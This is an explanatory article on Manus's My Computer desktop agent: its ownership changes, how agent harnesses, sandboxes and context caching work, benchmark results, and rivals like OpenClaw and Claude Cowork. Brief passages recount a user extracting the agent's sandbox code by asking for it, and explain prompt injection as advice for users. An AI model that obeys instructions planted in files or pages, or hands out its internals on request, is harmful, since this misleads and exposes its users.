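# My Computer, the Manus desktop agent launched under Meta in March 2026

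## What My Computer is and who owns it now

My Computer is a feature of the Manus desktop app that lets an AI agent sort and edit files, run commands and open programs on a user's own Mac or Windows PC. Manus released it on 16 March 2026, while Meta owned the company. In April 2026, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and Manus has since left Meta, resuming independent operations on 1 September. The app, previously called Manus Desktop, became Manus Studio on 28 September.

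Manus is the name of both the agent and the company that makes it. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The product no longer belongs to Meta, though it did in the spring of 2026, when articles such as The Next Web's *Meta’s Manus AI agent arrives on your desktop to take on OpenClaw* (2026) described it as Meta's. OpenClaw is a free rival that runs on the user's own machine.

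Some of Manus's former investors bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). A person close to Manus told Caixin that the buyers included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. Tencent also took over the stake that the American firm Benchmark had held before the Meta deal, which made it the largest shareholder. In October Butterfly Effect raised more than US$500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, puts the company's expected value at about double Meta's reported offer. If the whole round consisted of new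 shares, its investors together now hold roughly an eighth of Manus. Tencent is therefore probably still the largest shareholder, though that claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke before the round. The founders still run the company, as Manus announced on the day it became independent again.

The main dates, most of them from Manus's own index of its posts, are these:

- 6 March 2025: Manus opens its agent to invited users.
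- 15 December 2025: Manus releases version 1.6.
- 29 December 2025: Manus announces that it is joining Meta.
- 16 March 2026: Manus releases My Computer.
- 27 April 2026: China orders Meta to undo the purchase.
- 1 September 2026: Manus resumes independent operations.
- 28 September 2026: Manus releases version 2.0 and renames the desktop app.
- 8 October 2026: Butterfly Effect announces its new funding.

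The December 2025 release of Manus was version 1.6, though some reference pages date Manus 2.0 to that month. Anything written about "Manus 2.0" before late September 2026 probably has the wrong version number.

### Chatbots, agents and the loop

A chatbot answers in text, so someone who asks it how to rename three hundred invoices gets instructions and must rename the files themselves. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal the user has set. An agent given the same request will rename the files itself if all goes well.

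The Manus desktop app has a free chat mode that answers questions and an agent that carries out tasks. Manus charges only when a request starts the agent.

The language model produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. It learned to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and this ability is enough for it to answer questions, write programs and draw up plans. It needs a harness to open a folder or send an email. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, keeps the working record of the task and runs the actions the model chooses.

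The model and harness take turns, as the example below illustrates. It uses a request from Manus's launch examples, in which an accountant needs hundreds of invoices renamed to a standard format, but the details are invented.

1. The harness sends the model the accountant's request, together with a description of the available tools, one of which runs commands on the computer.
2. The model replies with an action: list everything in the invoice folder.
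3. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the record. The result is a few hundred names like "scan0147.pdf", which reveal nothing about what is inside.
4. The model receives the longer record and chooses again. This time it asks for the text of one invoice, to find out where the date and the supplier appear.
5. Next it writes a short script that renames every file. The harness runs the script and records that nine files failed, because they are photographs and contain no text to extract.
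6. The model asks to look at those nine as images, renames them one at a time, and lists the folder once more to check.

The loop stops when the model replies with a report or a question for the user instead of another action. Yong Qian, the founder of OmniEdge and an early user of the 2025 version, described much the same process to Fortune (2025). He said Manus "creates a task list, performs each step one by one", fixes what goes wrong and asks when it needs new instructions.

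Step 6 separates this from ordinary automation. A conventional renaming script would have skipped the nine photographs or crashed on them, and would not have tried anything else, because its programmer fixed every step in advance. An agent's next action depends on the result of the previous one, so it can recover from surprises. For the same reason, neither the user nor Manus can list beforehand exactly which commands a task will involve.

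### Why the harness matters

Manus's business has mostly been the harness around the model. The company built its agent on other firms' models, and it picks among several of them for different parts of a single task. On 29 September 2026 it launched Manus Flex, which lets users plug in a model from an outside provider and pay that provider directly. According to Manus's announcement, which Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026) reprints, Manus still controls the harness, including the planning system, the tools and the places where work runs.

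A harness affects cost as well as results. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token, so a harness that sends the model an unnecessarily long record at each turn of the loop makes every turn more expensive. Manus reported that Cascade, the harness in version 2.0, used 23.2% fewer tokens than its predecessor, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. These are the company's own figures for one configuration and may not apply to other work. imec, a Belgian research institute, set up a cleaner comparison, running the same two models in each of three harnesses and measuring both token use and accuracy. Accuracy matters in any such test because a harness can easily save tokens by leaving out something the model needed.

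### The command line

The command line, or terminal, is a text interface where users type commands to control files and programs. Every Mac and Windows PC has one, though most people never open it. On a Mac, typing "mv" followed by a file's old name and its new name renames the file. A slightly longer command renames every file in a folder, which takes a few minutes instead of an afternoon of clicking.

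The command line suits a language model well because the model produces text, the command line accepts text, and what comes back (a list of files, an error message) is usually text too. The agent doesn't have to find a button on the screen or work out whether a menu has opened. Manus' *What is the "My Computer" feature capable of?* draws this contrast with graphical automation tools, and describes how the agent reads, edits and renames files and launches applications by running commands. The agent can also use any command-line program already on the machine, such as Python for running scripts or Git for tracking changes to code. Manus Studio has since added a way to operate apps on screen, but typed commands remain the core of My Computer.

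### The cloud sandbox

Before March 2026 the agent ran its commands in a cloud sandbox, and it still does for many tasks. A cloud sandbox is an isolated virtual computer on a provider's servers, where an agent can act without affecting the user's machine. "Virtual" means software imitates a complete computer, so one physical server can host many virtual computers, each with its own files.

Manus gives each task its own sandbox with a file system, a browser, network access and other software. The agent can do almost anything inside the sandbox, including changing system files or wiping the disk. If it breaks the sandbox beyond repair, Manus starts a new one. An idle sandbox goes to sleep, and Manus may recycle it after 7 days for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user then reopens the task, Manus restores uploaded attachments and finished work to a new sandbox, but not temporary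 files.

Isolation makes it tolerable to give the agent so much freedom. A mistaken deletion in a sandbox destroys, at worst, the work of one task, while the same command on the accountant's laptop could destroy the only copy of the invoices. But the sandbox starts empty, so the accountant has to upload the invoices for the agent to rename, then download them again.

### Connectors and credits

A connector is an authorised link between Manus and another service, such as Gmail or Slack. The user signs in once and gives permission, and the agent can then, for example, read a calendar or send a message. Connectors act on accounts rather than on a computer, so they work the same way whether the rest of the task runs in a sandbox or on a laptop. Manus switches them off when a user invites collaborators into a task, because a collaborator could otherwise tell the agent to use someone else's email.

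Manus charges for work in credits. Its *What are the rules for credits consumption?* lists three main things that use them up: tokens processed by the models, virtual machines in the cloud, and outside services that charge for access, such as financial databases. A long task with many turns of the loop therefore costs more than a short one, and users cannot know the exact price in advance. Pro subscriptions start at $20 a month for 4,000 credits, or half a cent per credit. Free users get 1,000 credits when they register and 300 more each day, but can spend only 1,500 of the daily credits in a month. Manus refunds credits when a task fails because of a technical fault on its side.

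### Where the planning happens and where the commands run

My Computer runs commands on the user's computer, but the agent plans and decides each step of the loop in the Manus cloud, according to Manus's current manual for the desktop app. The product's name, and the word "local" that often comes with it, can give the false impression that the model also runs on the user's computer.

Manus now offers three places to run commands. The company added the newest, the Cloud Computer, in April 2026. It is a rented virtual machine that stays on around the clock. Manus' *Introducing Cloud Computer* tells users to set it up on a settings page also called "My Computer", although the machine is on a server and has no access to the user's own files.

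| Where the commands run | What the agent finds there | How long it is available | Where the planning happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sandbox | Files from the current task | Until Manus recycles it after a spell of disuse | In the cloud |
| The user's own Mac or PC | The user's files, programs and hardware | While the machine is on, awake and running the app | In the cloud |
| Cloud Computer | Files and programs from earlier tasks on the same machine | As long as the user pays | In the cloud |

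The last column never changes. Manus Flex alters only whose servers run the model.

The model that decides what My Computer does next runs in the cloud, even when the agent uses the graphics processor in a user's machine to run a second language model, as Manus advertised at launch. The agent operates that local model as a tool, much as it might operate a spreadsheet program. Manus accordingly charges the same rate for a task on the user's computer as for an equivalent one in the cloud, even when the user's hardware does most of the computing. This seems a little hard on the customer, since credits partly pay for virtual machines. Manus's reasoning is that the price depends on the complexity of the task, not on where the commands run.

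A single task can involve several locations. In another launch example, a user who is out without a laptop needs to send a client a contract stored on a computer at home. The user makes the request from a phone, and Manus plans the task in the cloud. It then searches for the contract on the home computer, which has to be awake, and sends the email through the Gmail connector, which runs in the cloud. If a feature does not work on the user's computer, Manus may temporarily move the task to the cloud, and the app displays a notice that it has done so.

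For anyone deciding whether to use My Computer on private documents, where the planning happens matters at least as much as where the commands run. Choosing a folder does not upload it, but when the agent reads a file, the content becomes part of the task, and the model that interprets it is in the cloud. The accountant's invoices can stay on the laptop, but the agent may still send the suppliers' names and the amounts they charged to a server, because it has to read them to choose the new file names.

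## Manus as a cloud agent in 2025

For its first year, Manus both planned its work and ran its commands in the cloud. Three people led Butterfly Effect, the company that built it. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had earlier started Nightingale Technology, whose two AI assistants gained more than two million corporate users, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). He founded Butterfly Effect in 2022, and its first product was Monica, a browser extension that offered several companies' language models through one interface. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had founded Peak Labs and developed a search engine called Magi. Zhang Tao ran the product side.

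The team began work on Manus in October 2024 and opened it to people with invitation codes on 6 March 2025. Codes were scarce, and ChinaTalk's *Manus* reported resale listings at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000) but questioned whether anyone had paid that much. TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025) gives a more plausible figure, reporting that some codes sold for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

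Manus wasn't ready for the attention. Zhang admitted that the company had designed its infrastructure only for demonstrations, and early users told Fortune that the agent was slow, sometimes crashed before finishing and made factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "actually a half-finished product". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, did praise the quality of its results but said it took longer than Deep Research, OpenAI's rival research agent.

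The company left China within months. The American investment firm Benchmark had led a $75 million funding round around the time of the launch, and in May the US Treasury began reviewing it under new rules on American investment in Chinese AI. In June Zhang said the headquarters had moved to Singapore, as zhangxinyue reported in *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (2025). By July Butterfly Effect had shut down its China team to reduce geopolitical risk, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays 3 billion for Manus AI*. About 40 of its roughly 120 employees there moved to Singapore, and the company laid off the rest. It had never sold Manus in China, so it lost few customers by leaving.

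### How a cloud task ran

One example on Manus's launch site was a request for a list of all the business-to-business companies in a recent batch from Y Combinator, an American startup investor. The smaller steps below are a reconstruction, but the account of how the system works comes from Manus and its suppliers.

A planner agent first split the request into subtasks: find the batch on Y Combinator's website, open each company's page, work out who its customers are, and build a table. Executor agents carried out the subtasks, according to Tizkova in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*. E2B sells the sandbox software that Manus used, so its case study is also an advertisement. Ji had described a similar division of labour in March 2025 that also included a "knowledge agent". The user communicated only with the executor, which could not see the details of the other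 agents' work, and this kept its record of the task shorter.

Manus also started a virtual machine for the session in about 150 milliseconds. The machine ran on Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for creating small virtual machines quickly. Manus had first tried Docker, which runs programs in containers that share the host computer's operating system. Containers lack some features of a complete operating system, and the agent needed to install applications as a person would. Tizkova adds that Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start. Containers usually start much faster, so the delay may have come from how Manus had set them up.

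The executor had 27 tools inside the machine, by Zhang's count. It could use them to open and scroll through web pages, save images, run terminal commands, and create, edit or delete files. For the Y Combinator list, it might open the directory, save the text, write a short Python script to extract the company names, and then visit the pages one at a time. If a site required a password or proof that the visitor was human, Manus could pause the machine until the user dealt with it, then continue from the same point.

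Within days of the launch, a user on X got the code that ran the agent's sandbox, along with a list of 29 tools, by asking Manus for the code. Ji replied that the code was only lightly disguised and did nothing except receive commands from the agents. This design is reasonable because the agent can read everything in its sandbox, so nothing secret should be kept there.

Manus could also start many of these machines at once. With Wide Research, released on 31 July 2025, one request could set many agents to work in parallel, for example on every company in the Fortune 500. Other multi-agent systems often give each agent a fixed role, such as manager or coder. Manus' *Introducing Wide Research* described each subagent as a complete, general-purpose copy of Manus, so users didn't have to fit their requests to fixed roles. By December the company was running tens of thousands of sandboxes with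 three operations staff, according to Amazon's *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025).

### Context engineering

A model's context is the text it receives at each turn of the loop. Manus put much of its effort into deciding what to include in that text, as Ji explained in the July essay *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025). By then the team had rebuilt the agent's framework four times.

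Ji gave top priority to reusing text the model had already processed. A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and these depend only on the text up to that point. The provider can store them in a KV cache and, when a new request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, compute only the part that is new. This matters far more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent rereads a long record to write one short command. In Manus, the model read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.30 per million tokens of cached input.

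A rough calculation shows how much caching lowers the price of a task. Ji put the average task at around 50 tool calls. If each call adds 1,500 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,500 tokens on the first turn, 3,000 on the second and 75,000 on the last, or about 1.9 million in total. Without a cache, this costs $5.74. With a perfect cache, only the 1,500 new tokens on each turn cost the full price, and the total falls to about 78 cents. The 1,500 is an assumption, but it gives a realistic total. In December 2025 Manus reported that it had processed 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers, or about 1.8 million tokens per computer.

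If one token of the cached text changes, the provider must recompute everything after it, so a timestamp with seconds at the top of the record makes the cache useless. Manus kept the opening text constant and added new material only at the end. It also left the descriptions of all the tools in place, since they sit near the beginning. When the agent wasn't supposed to use a certain tool, the harness stopped the model from producing that tool's name. The names of all browser tools began with "browser_" and those of all command-line tools with "shell_", so the harness could rule out a whole group at once.

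Even a well-cached record eventually gets too long. Leading models at the time could take in 128,000 tokens or more, but a few web pages or PDFs can use that up, and accuracy tends to fall before the limit. Manus used the sandbox's files as extra memory, writing results to them and reading them back when needed. The harness could then drop a web page's text from the record if it kept the address, or a document's contents if it kept the file's location. Ji wanted every such cut to be reversible because nobody can tell which detail will matter ten steps later. Removing old text must also break the cache from that point on, a drawback Ji doesn't discuss, so choosing when to do it presumably takes some skill.

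On complex tasks the agent usually created a to-do list in a file called todo.md and rewrote it after each step. Each rewrite was meant to copy the goal to the end of the record, because models give the most weight to recent text and can miss something in the middle. After 40 tool calls, the user's original request is far back in the record.

Manus also left failed actions and error messages in the record, although developers are often inclined to delete them. If the harness had deleted the script's failure on the accountant's nine photographed invoices, the model would have had no evidence against trying the same script again.

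A record full of successes can also cause trouble, because models imitate patterns. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it tended to treat each one like the last. To break this pattern, the harness slightly varied the wording and layout of new entries in the record.

Ji's essay gives figures only for its advice on caching. For the other techniques, Ji relies on the company's experience and concedes that none of it is "universal truth". The explanations are plausible, and Manus had a great many tasks to learn from, but the essay includes no experiment comparing the agent with and without a given technique.

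### Whose models Manus ran on

Manus used context engineering instead of training its own model. Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier startup, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. Building on other firms' models let Manus release improvements in hours instead of weeks, and each new model from those firms improved the product without Manus having to do any training.

Manus used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, at least initially. On 10 March 2025 Ji confirmed that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for its own purposes. The team was already testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August TechNode reported that Manus operated only outside China because it relied on American models. By December Manus was getting models through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many companies, but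 Amazon did not name the ones Manus had chosen. When Meta agreed to buy Manus at the end of that month, Enterprise AI Trends described Manus as one of Anthropic's biggest customers and wrote that it relied heavily on Claude to drive the agent's loop.

Claude was therefore probably the main model throughout 2025. It may well still have been when Manus released My Computer in March 2026, but that is a guess based on an account from two and a half months earlier. Critics called Manus a "Claude wrapper", a thin layer over someone else's product. Test results should help settle whether the layer added anything, and Manus had some from its first day.

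### GAIA and the Remote Labor Index

GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one correct answer, which the agent must match exactly. Princeton's *Benchmark* describes three levels of questions: Level 1 usually needs one tool or a short chain of reasoning, Level 2 needs a combination of tools, and Level 3 needs a long plan with many actions.

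At launch Manus reported 86.5% on Level 1, against 74.3% for OpenAI and 67.9% for the previous best system, according to eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?*. On Level 2 the scores were much closer, at 70.1%, 69.1% and 67.4%. Flensted (2025) gives Manus's Level 3 score as 57.7%. These were the company's own results, and The Decoder pointed out that Manus had revealed too little about its technology for outsiders to check them easily. The chart on Manus's website started at 30% instead of zero, which made the lead look bigger.

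*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete jobs that people had done for money, rather than on questions with short factual answers. The researchers, most of them from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large jobs pulled the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

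Each agent received the client's brief and the files the freelancer had worked from. For each project, three human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is high for this kind of judgement, though most of the failures were probably easy to agree on.

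Manus ranked first of the six agents, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five (2.1%), and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed four (1.7%). A one-project lead is not statistically significant. The freelancers' price for the projects Manus completed was $1,720, out of $143,991 for the whole set.

Evaluators also compared pairs of AI attempts and chose the one closer to what the client wanted. These comparisons are better evidence that Manus was ahead, because they count partial progress on the projects that every agent failed. Manus scored 509 and Grok 4 scored 468, which means evaluators would prefer Manus's attempt about 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 441 in a harness supplied for the study. So the "wrapper" seems to have improved Manus's results, although the paper doesn't identify the models inside Manus, and a different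 model could account for part of the gap.

Most of the failures were obvious. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best on audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and simple data visualisations.

Manus's score then barely improved while others overtook it. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, version 1.5 scored 2.5% again and version 1.6 Max scored 2.92%, or seven projects. The best published score, from July 2026, is 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Newer models have come out since and could well do better.

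The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that some of the rise from 2.5% came from a more generous test. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The usual spending limit rose from $30 to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.3% and 8.3% with the same new set-up and the $50 limit, so the set-up can't explain the whole rise.

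### Versions 1.5 and 1.6

On 16 October 2025 Manus released version 1.5. Manus said the average task now took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 in April. The new version could take more text into account during a single task. It could also build complete web applications with user accounts and a database, open them in its own browser, and fix the faults it found. Subscribers got the full version, and everyone could use a cheaper one called Lite.

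Manus released version 1.6 on 15 December, adding a stronger agent called Max and tools for building phone apps and editing images on a canvas. The company reported that user satisfaction rose by 19.2% in a double-blind test. It had also measured a 15% improvement in quality for version 1.5. Neither gain appears in the Remote Labor Index, but the results are compatible because an agent can get much better at spreadsheets and still fail to produce an architect's drawings.

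At an event in Singapore on 20 August, Ji announced that Manus had an annual revenue run rate of $90 million, based on recent revenue of about $7.5 million a month. On 17 December, Manus put its run rate at more than $125 million, with over $100 million of that from subscriptions and other recurring revenue. The company then had 105 employees.

The company said it had grown by more than 20% a month since version 1.5. If it grew at that pace for two months to reach $125 million, it would have started from about $87 million in mid-October, slightly below the August figure. Unless Manus measured the two numbers differently, sales had stalled in early autumn and the new version revived them.

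### Browser Operator and the limits of the cloud

The browser in a cloud sandbox has none of the user's logins, and it connects from a data centre, which many websites treat as suspicious. On 18 November 2025 Manus introduced Browser Operator, an extension that avoided these problems by letting the agent work in the user's own copy of Chrome or Edge. It was at first a trial version for paying customers, according to AlternativeTo's *Manus Browser Operator beta launches for local automation in Chrome and Edge* (2025), and Manus opened it to everyone four days later.

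To use it, the user switched on a connector named "My Browser" and gave Manus a task. Manus asked for permission to take control, which the user granted for that session by clicking "Authorize". The agent then opened a new tab in a group named after the task. The user could watch, take over by clicking into the tab, or stop the agent by closing it. Because the browser was already signed in, the agent could use subscription services such as PitchBook (a database of private companies) or a firm's own customer records. Manus said the agent had trouble with drag-and-drop and multi-page forms, among other weaknesses, and advised users to check what it would see before authorising it on a site with sensitive information.

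Manus promoted Browser Operator mainly as a way to avoid unfamiliar login attempts and tests to prove that the visitor is human. Websites use those obstacles to tell people from programs, but a visit through Browser Operator looked like an ordinary one from a familiar customer. The agent had the user's access to every site where the browser was signed in. This required users to trust it much more than an agent in an empty sandbox, and Manus was asking for that trust four months before My Computer.

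In October 2025 Microsoft announced an option in File Explorer, the Windows program for browsing folders, that would let a user select local documents or pictures, right-click, and choose "create website with Manus". Windows Latest's *File Explorer to get AI agents soon* (2025) described it as a way to skip the manual upload. Fortune (2025), in an article on Meta's purchase, noted that Microsoft had tested Manus on Windows 11 PCs that year. By contrast, Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a Windows computer in the cloud. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) names Manus as a user.

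A Windows machine in the cloud lets an agent run more programs. According to Tizkova, Manus planned to extend its agent to Windows and Android because some information and services are not on the web. But a cloud machine doesn't contain the user's own files or the software they have installed and configured, and it can't use the graphics processor in their computer. The File Explorer option passed along only files the user had selected manually, so it couldn't help someone who wanted the agent to find the right file.

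Browser Operator worked only inside the browser. It could sign in to an accountant's bookkeeping website and look up every supplier, but it could not rename the invoices in a folder on the accountant's computer.

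## OpenClaw, Perplexity and the move to the user's own machine

Programmers let agents work on their own computers before most other people did. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, runs in the terminal, where it can read and change the files on a developer's machine, including files that aren't code, such as invoices. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but they quickly began using it for almost everything else.

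An agent run from a terminal can reach files and programs that a cloud sandbox lacks, but few people are comfortable using a terminal. Between November 2025 and March 2026, several developers gave users other ways to work with a local agent, either through a chat app or through an ordinary desktop app built around the agent.

OpenClaw, the free agent that drew enormous attention in late January 2026, probably sped up a move to the user's own machine that some companies had already begun. Manus had put its agent into users' own browsers the previous November, and Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for people who don't program, on 12 January, about two weeks before OpenClaw took off. Several later products promised to be easier or safer than OpenClaw.

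### From WhatsApp relay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw as a weekend project after leaving PSPDFKit, the PDF software company he founded in 2010. OpenClaw is at least the project's fifth name, and articles often get the dates wrong. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, extracted the names from the project's Git history, the log of changes to its code.

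| Date | Name | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | Command-line relay for WhatsApp |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | WhatsApp gateway for AI agents |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdbot (at first in capitals) | Personal AI assistant |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Personal AI assistant |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Personal AI assistant |

Steinberger began with a command-line tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages, and the agent came later. He added Telegram to the project's description on 8 December and first called the project a personal assistant on 19 December, 25 days after the first version.

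Steinberger explained the later names in *Introducing OpenClaw*. The assistant was originally called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He and users came up with Moltbot, a reference to lobsters shedding their shells, in a brainstorm at five in the morning. That name "never quite rolled off the tongue", so three days later he changed it to OpenClaw, this time after a trademark search.

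Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, exactly 16 weeks before Manus released My Computer, and the current name dates from January. The Next Web, in its article of 18 March on My Computer, put OpenClaw's arrival in February. It seems to have mistaken the surge of interest for the release. A guide by Verdent, an AI company, correctly dates the first version to November but wrongly calls it Clawdbot.

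OpenClaw's popularity surged on GitHub, the website where Steinberger shares the code. Users there can star a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars when it got its current name, and two million people had visited the project in a single week. It had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by 15 February, according to Willison (2026), and 247,000 stars by 2 March. It gained about 6,000 stars a day in the first half of February and 3,400 a day in the second half. By this measure, interest was still high but already declining when My Computer came out. Stars don't show how many people installed the program or kept using it, and some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that another entrepreneur launched in late January.

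On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. The code remains free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. By March the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai had announced services built on OpenClaw, while the Chinese government was restricting its use in state agencies and banks.

### How OpenClaw works

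OpenClaw's central part is the Gateway, a harness that runs continuously on the user's own machine or on a server the user controls. It stores each conversation and passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the tools.

Suppose the accountant is on a train and sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking for all the invoices from one supplier. The Gateway, on the office computer, receives the message and starts the usual loop with the model. The agent searches the invoice folder and sends the files back through WhatsApp. The accountant doesn't open a terminal, but someone had to use one to set up the system.

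OpenClaw also works with Telegram, Signal and Discord. Binns (2026) notes that the user doesn't have to keep a separate browser tab open for it, a small convenience that probably helped it spread. A chat app also lets the user reach the computer from a phone.

Skills are add-ons that give the agent instructions for a particular job. Each is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with a short description and the instructions, which mostly cover which tools to call and how. The accountant might write one that sets out the firm's format for invoice names. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and users can install others or write their own. If two versions conflict, OpenClaw uses the one in the agent's working folder. Because a skill can tell the agent to run commands, installing one from a stranger takes about as much trust as installing a stranger's program.

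The Gateway can also start work without receiving a message. A timer starts the agent at set intervals to go through a checklist, and the agent contacts the user only if something needs attention. For example, it could look for new invoices in the accountant's inbox every morning. This is why people describe OpenClaw as "proactive". The checks can get expensive, because the model has to read the record each time, even when nothing has arrived.

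OpenClaw has no model of its own, so users connect Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, or run a model on their own hardware. The choice affects how capable, expensive and private the agent is. A cloud model receives the text of every file the agent reads, as it does with Manus, although The Next Web described OpenClaw as able to work "without sending everything to a cloud server". Keeping an entire task on the user's own machine requires a local model, and the models that fit on an ordinary computer are generally weaker.

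OpenClaw's commands aren't isolated from the rest of the computer unless the user sets up a sandbox, which is off by default even in version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026. One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't run a command line.

This left an opening for a simpler product. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, advertised during the Super Bowl in February and promised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a username.

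### Claude Cowork and the virtual machine

By then, Anthropic had added a simpler agent, Claude Cowork, in a tab of its desktop app. Cowork has the same foundations as Claude Code but doesn't need a terminal. It was released on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Mac users on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic extended it to the $20 Pro plan four days later, to business plans on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February.

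The user attaches a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic suggested uses such as sorting and renaming downloads and turning screenshots into an expense spreadsheet. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, tried Cowork on the first day with a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked which recent drafts were unpublished and which of those were closest to ready. Claude ran a terminal command that found 46 drafts, searched his website 44 times to see which had already appeared, and recommended three. He liked the answer, although one of the three had already been published in a software manual, which a search of his blog would not cover.

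The folder's address in that first command began with "/sessions/", so Willison suspected that Claude was viewing it from inside a sealed environment. He then had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork starts a Linux virtual machine on the Mac, using Apple's virtualisation software. The virtual machine can access the attached folder but should not be able to access the rest of the disk.

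Cowork gave the agent a sandbox on the user's own computer, with access to selected folders. The accountant no longer had to upload the invoices, and a badly written script could not wipe the rest of the laptop. But the sandbox ran commands in Linux, so they could not start the Mac or Windows programs the user had installed.

A virtual machine doesn't protect the files in the shared folder. According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, the agent can read and change every file there that the user's own account can. At launch, Anthropic promised that Claude would ask before any significant action, but warned that Claude might misunderstand an instruction and delete something. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that Cowork now needs explicit permission to permanently delete a file.

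The launch advice also included watching for signs of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a file, page or message for an instruction. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. But he preferred Cowork's default to his own habit of running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, which suggests that expert users weren't necessarily more careful.

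Anthropic has since changed the design. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a version in which the harness runs directly on the computer and only shell commands and Claude's own code run in the virtual machine. Organisations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting to move to this version when Anthropic wrote the page. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic began using the cloud to run new tasks for users on individual plans, with the desktop app fetching local files as needed. This is closer to My Computer's design, except that Cowork now runs its code on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's machine.

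### Manus in Your Chat

Manus copied the chat-app interface before it moved to the desktop. On 16 February 2026 it introduced Manus in Your Chat, which let all users, including those on the free plan, give the agent tasks through Telegram. They connected by scanning a QR code, which took about a minute, and could then send text, voice messages, photos or documents and receive finished work in the same conversation. They could choose between the Max and Lite versions of the agent.

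In its announcement, Manus conceded that personal agents in chat apps were not new, but complained that most were hard to set up and had unpredictable costs. Its own version needed "no command lines, configuration files, or API tokens". It did not entirely solve the cost problem, because Manus charges credits for every task and, as TestingCatalog's *Manus AI launched 24/7 Agent via Telegram and got suspended* pointed out, an always-available agent encourages people to use it more.

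The resemblance to OpenClaw was mostly superficial. The agent did all its work in Manus's cloud and could see only the messages a user sent it, not the user's other chats or computer. A user who wanted it to work on a local document still had to send it the document.

Manus started releasing the feature shortly before the official announcement, and Telegram soon suspended the agent's account. TestingCatalog reported at the time that neither Telegram nor Meta had commented publicly. Some users then found their own Telegram accounts frozen after they connected them. Manus attributed this to automatic spam filters that mistook a sudden burst of activity for a bot. The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Manus. The company told users to appeal to Telegram by email and recommended starting with small tasks.

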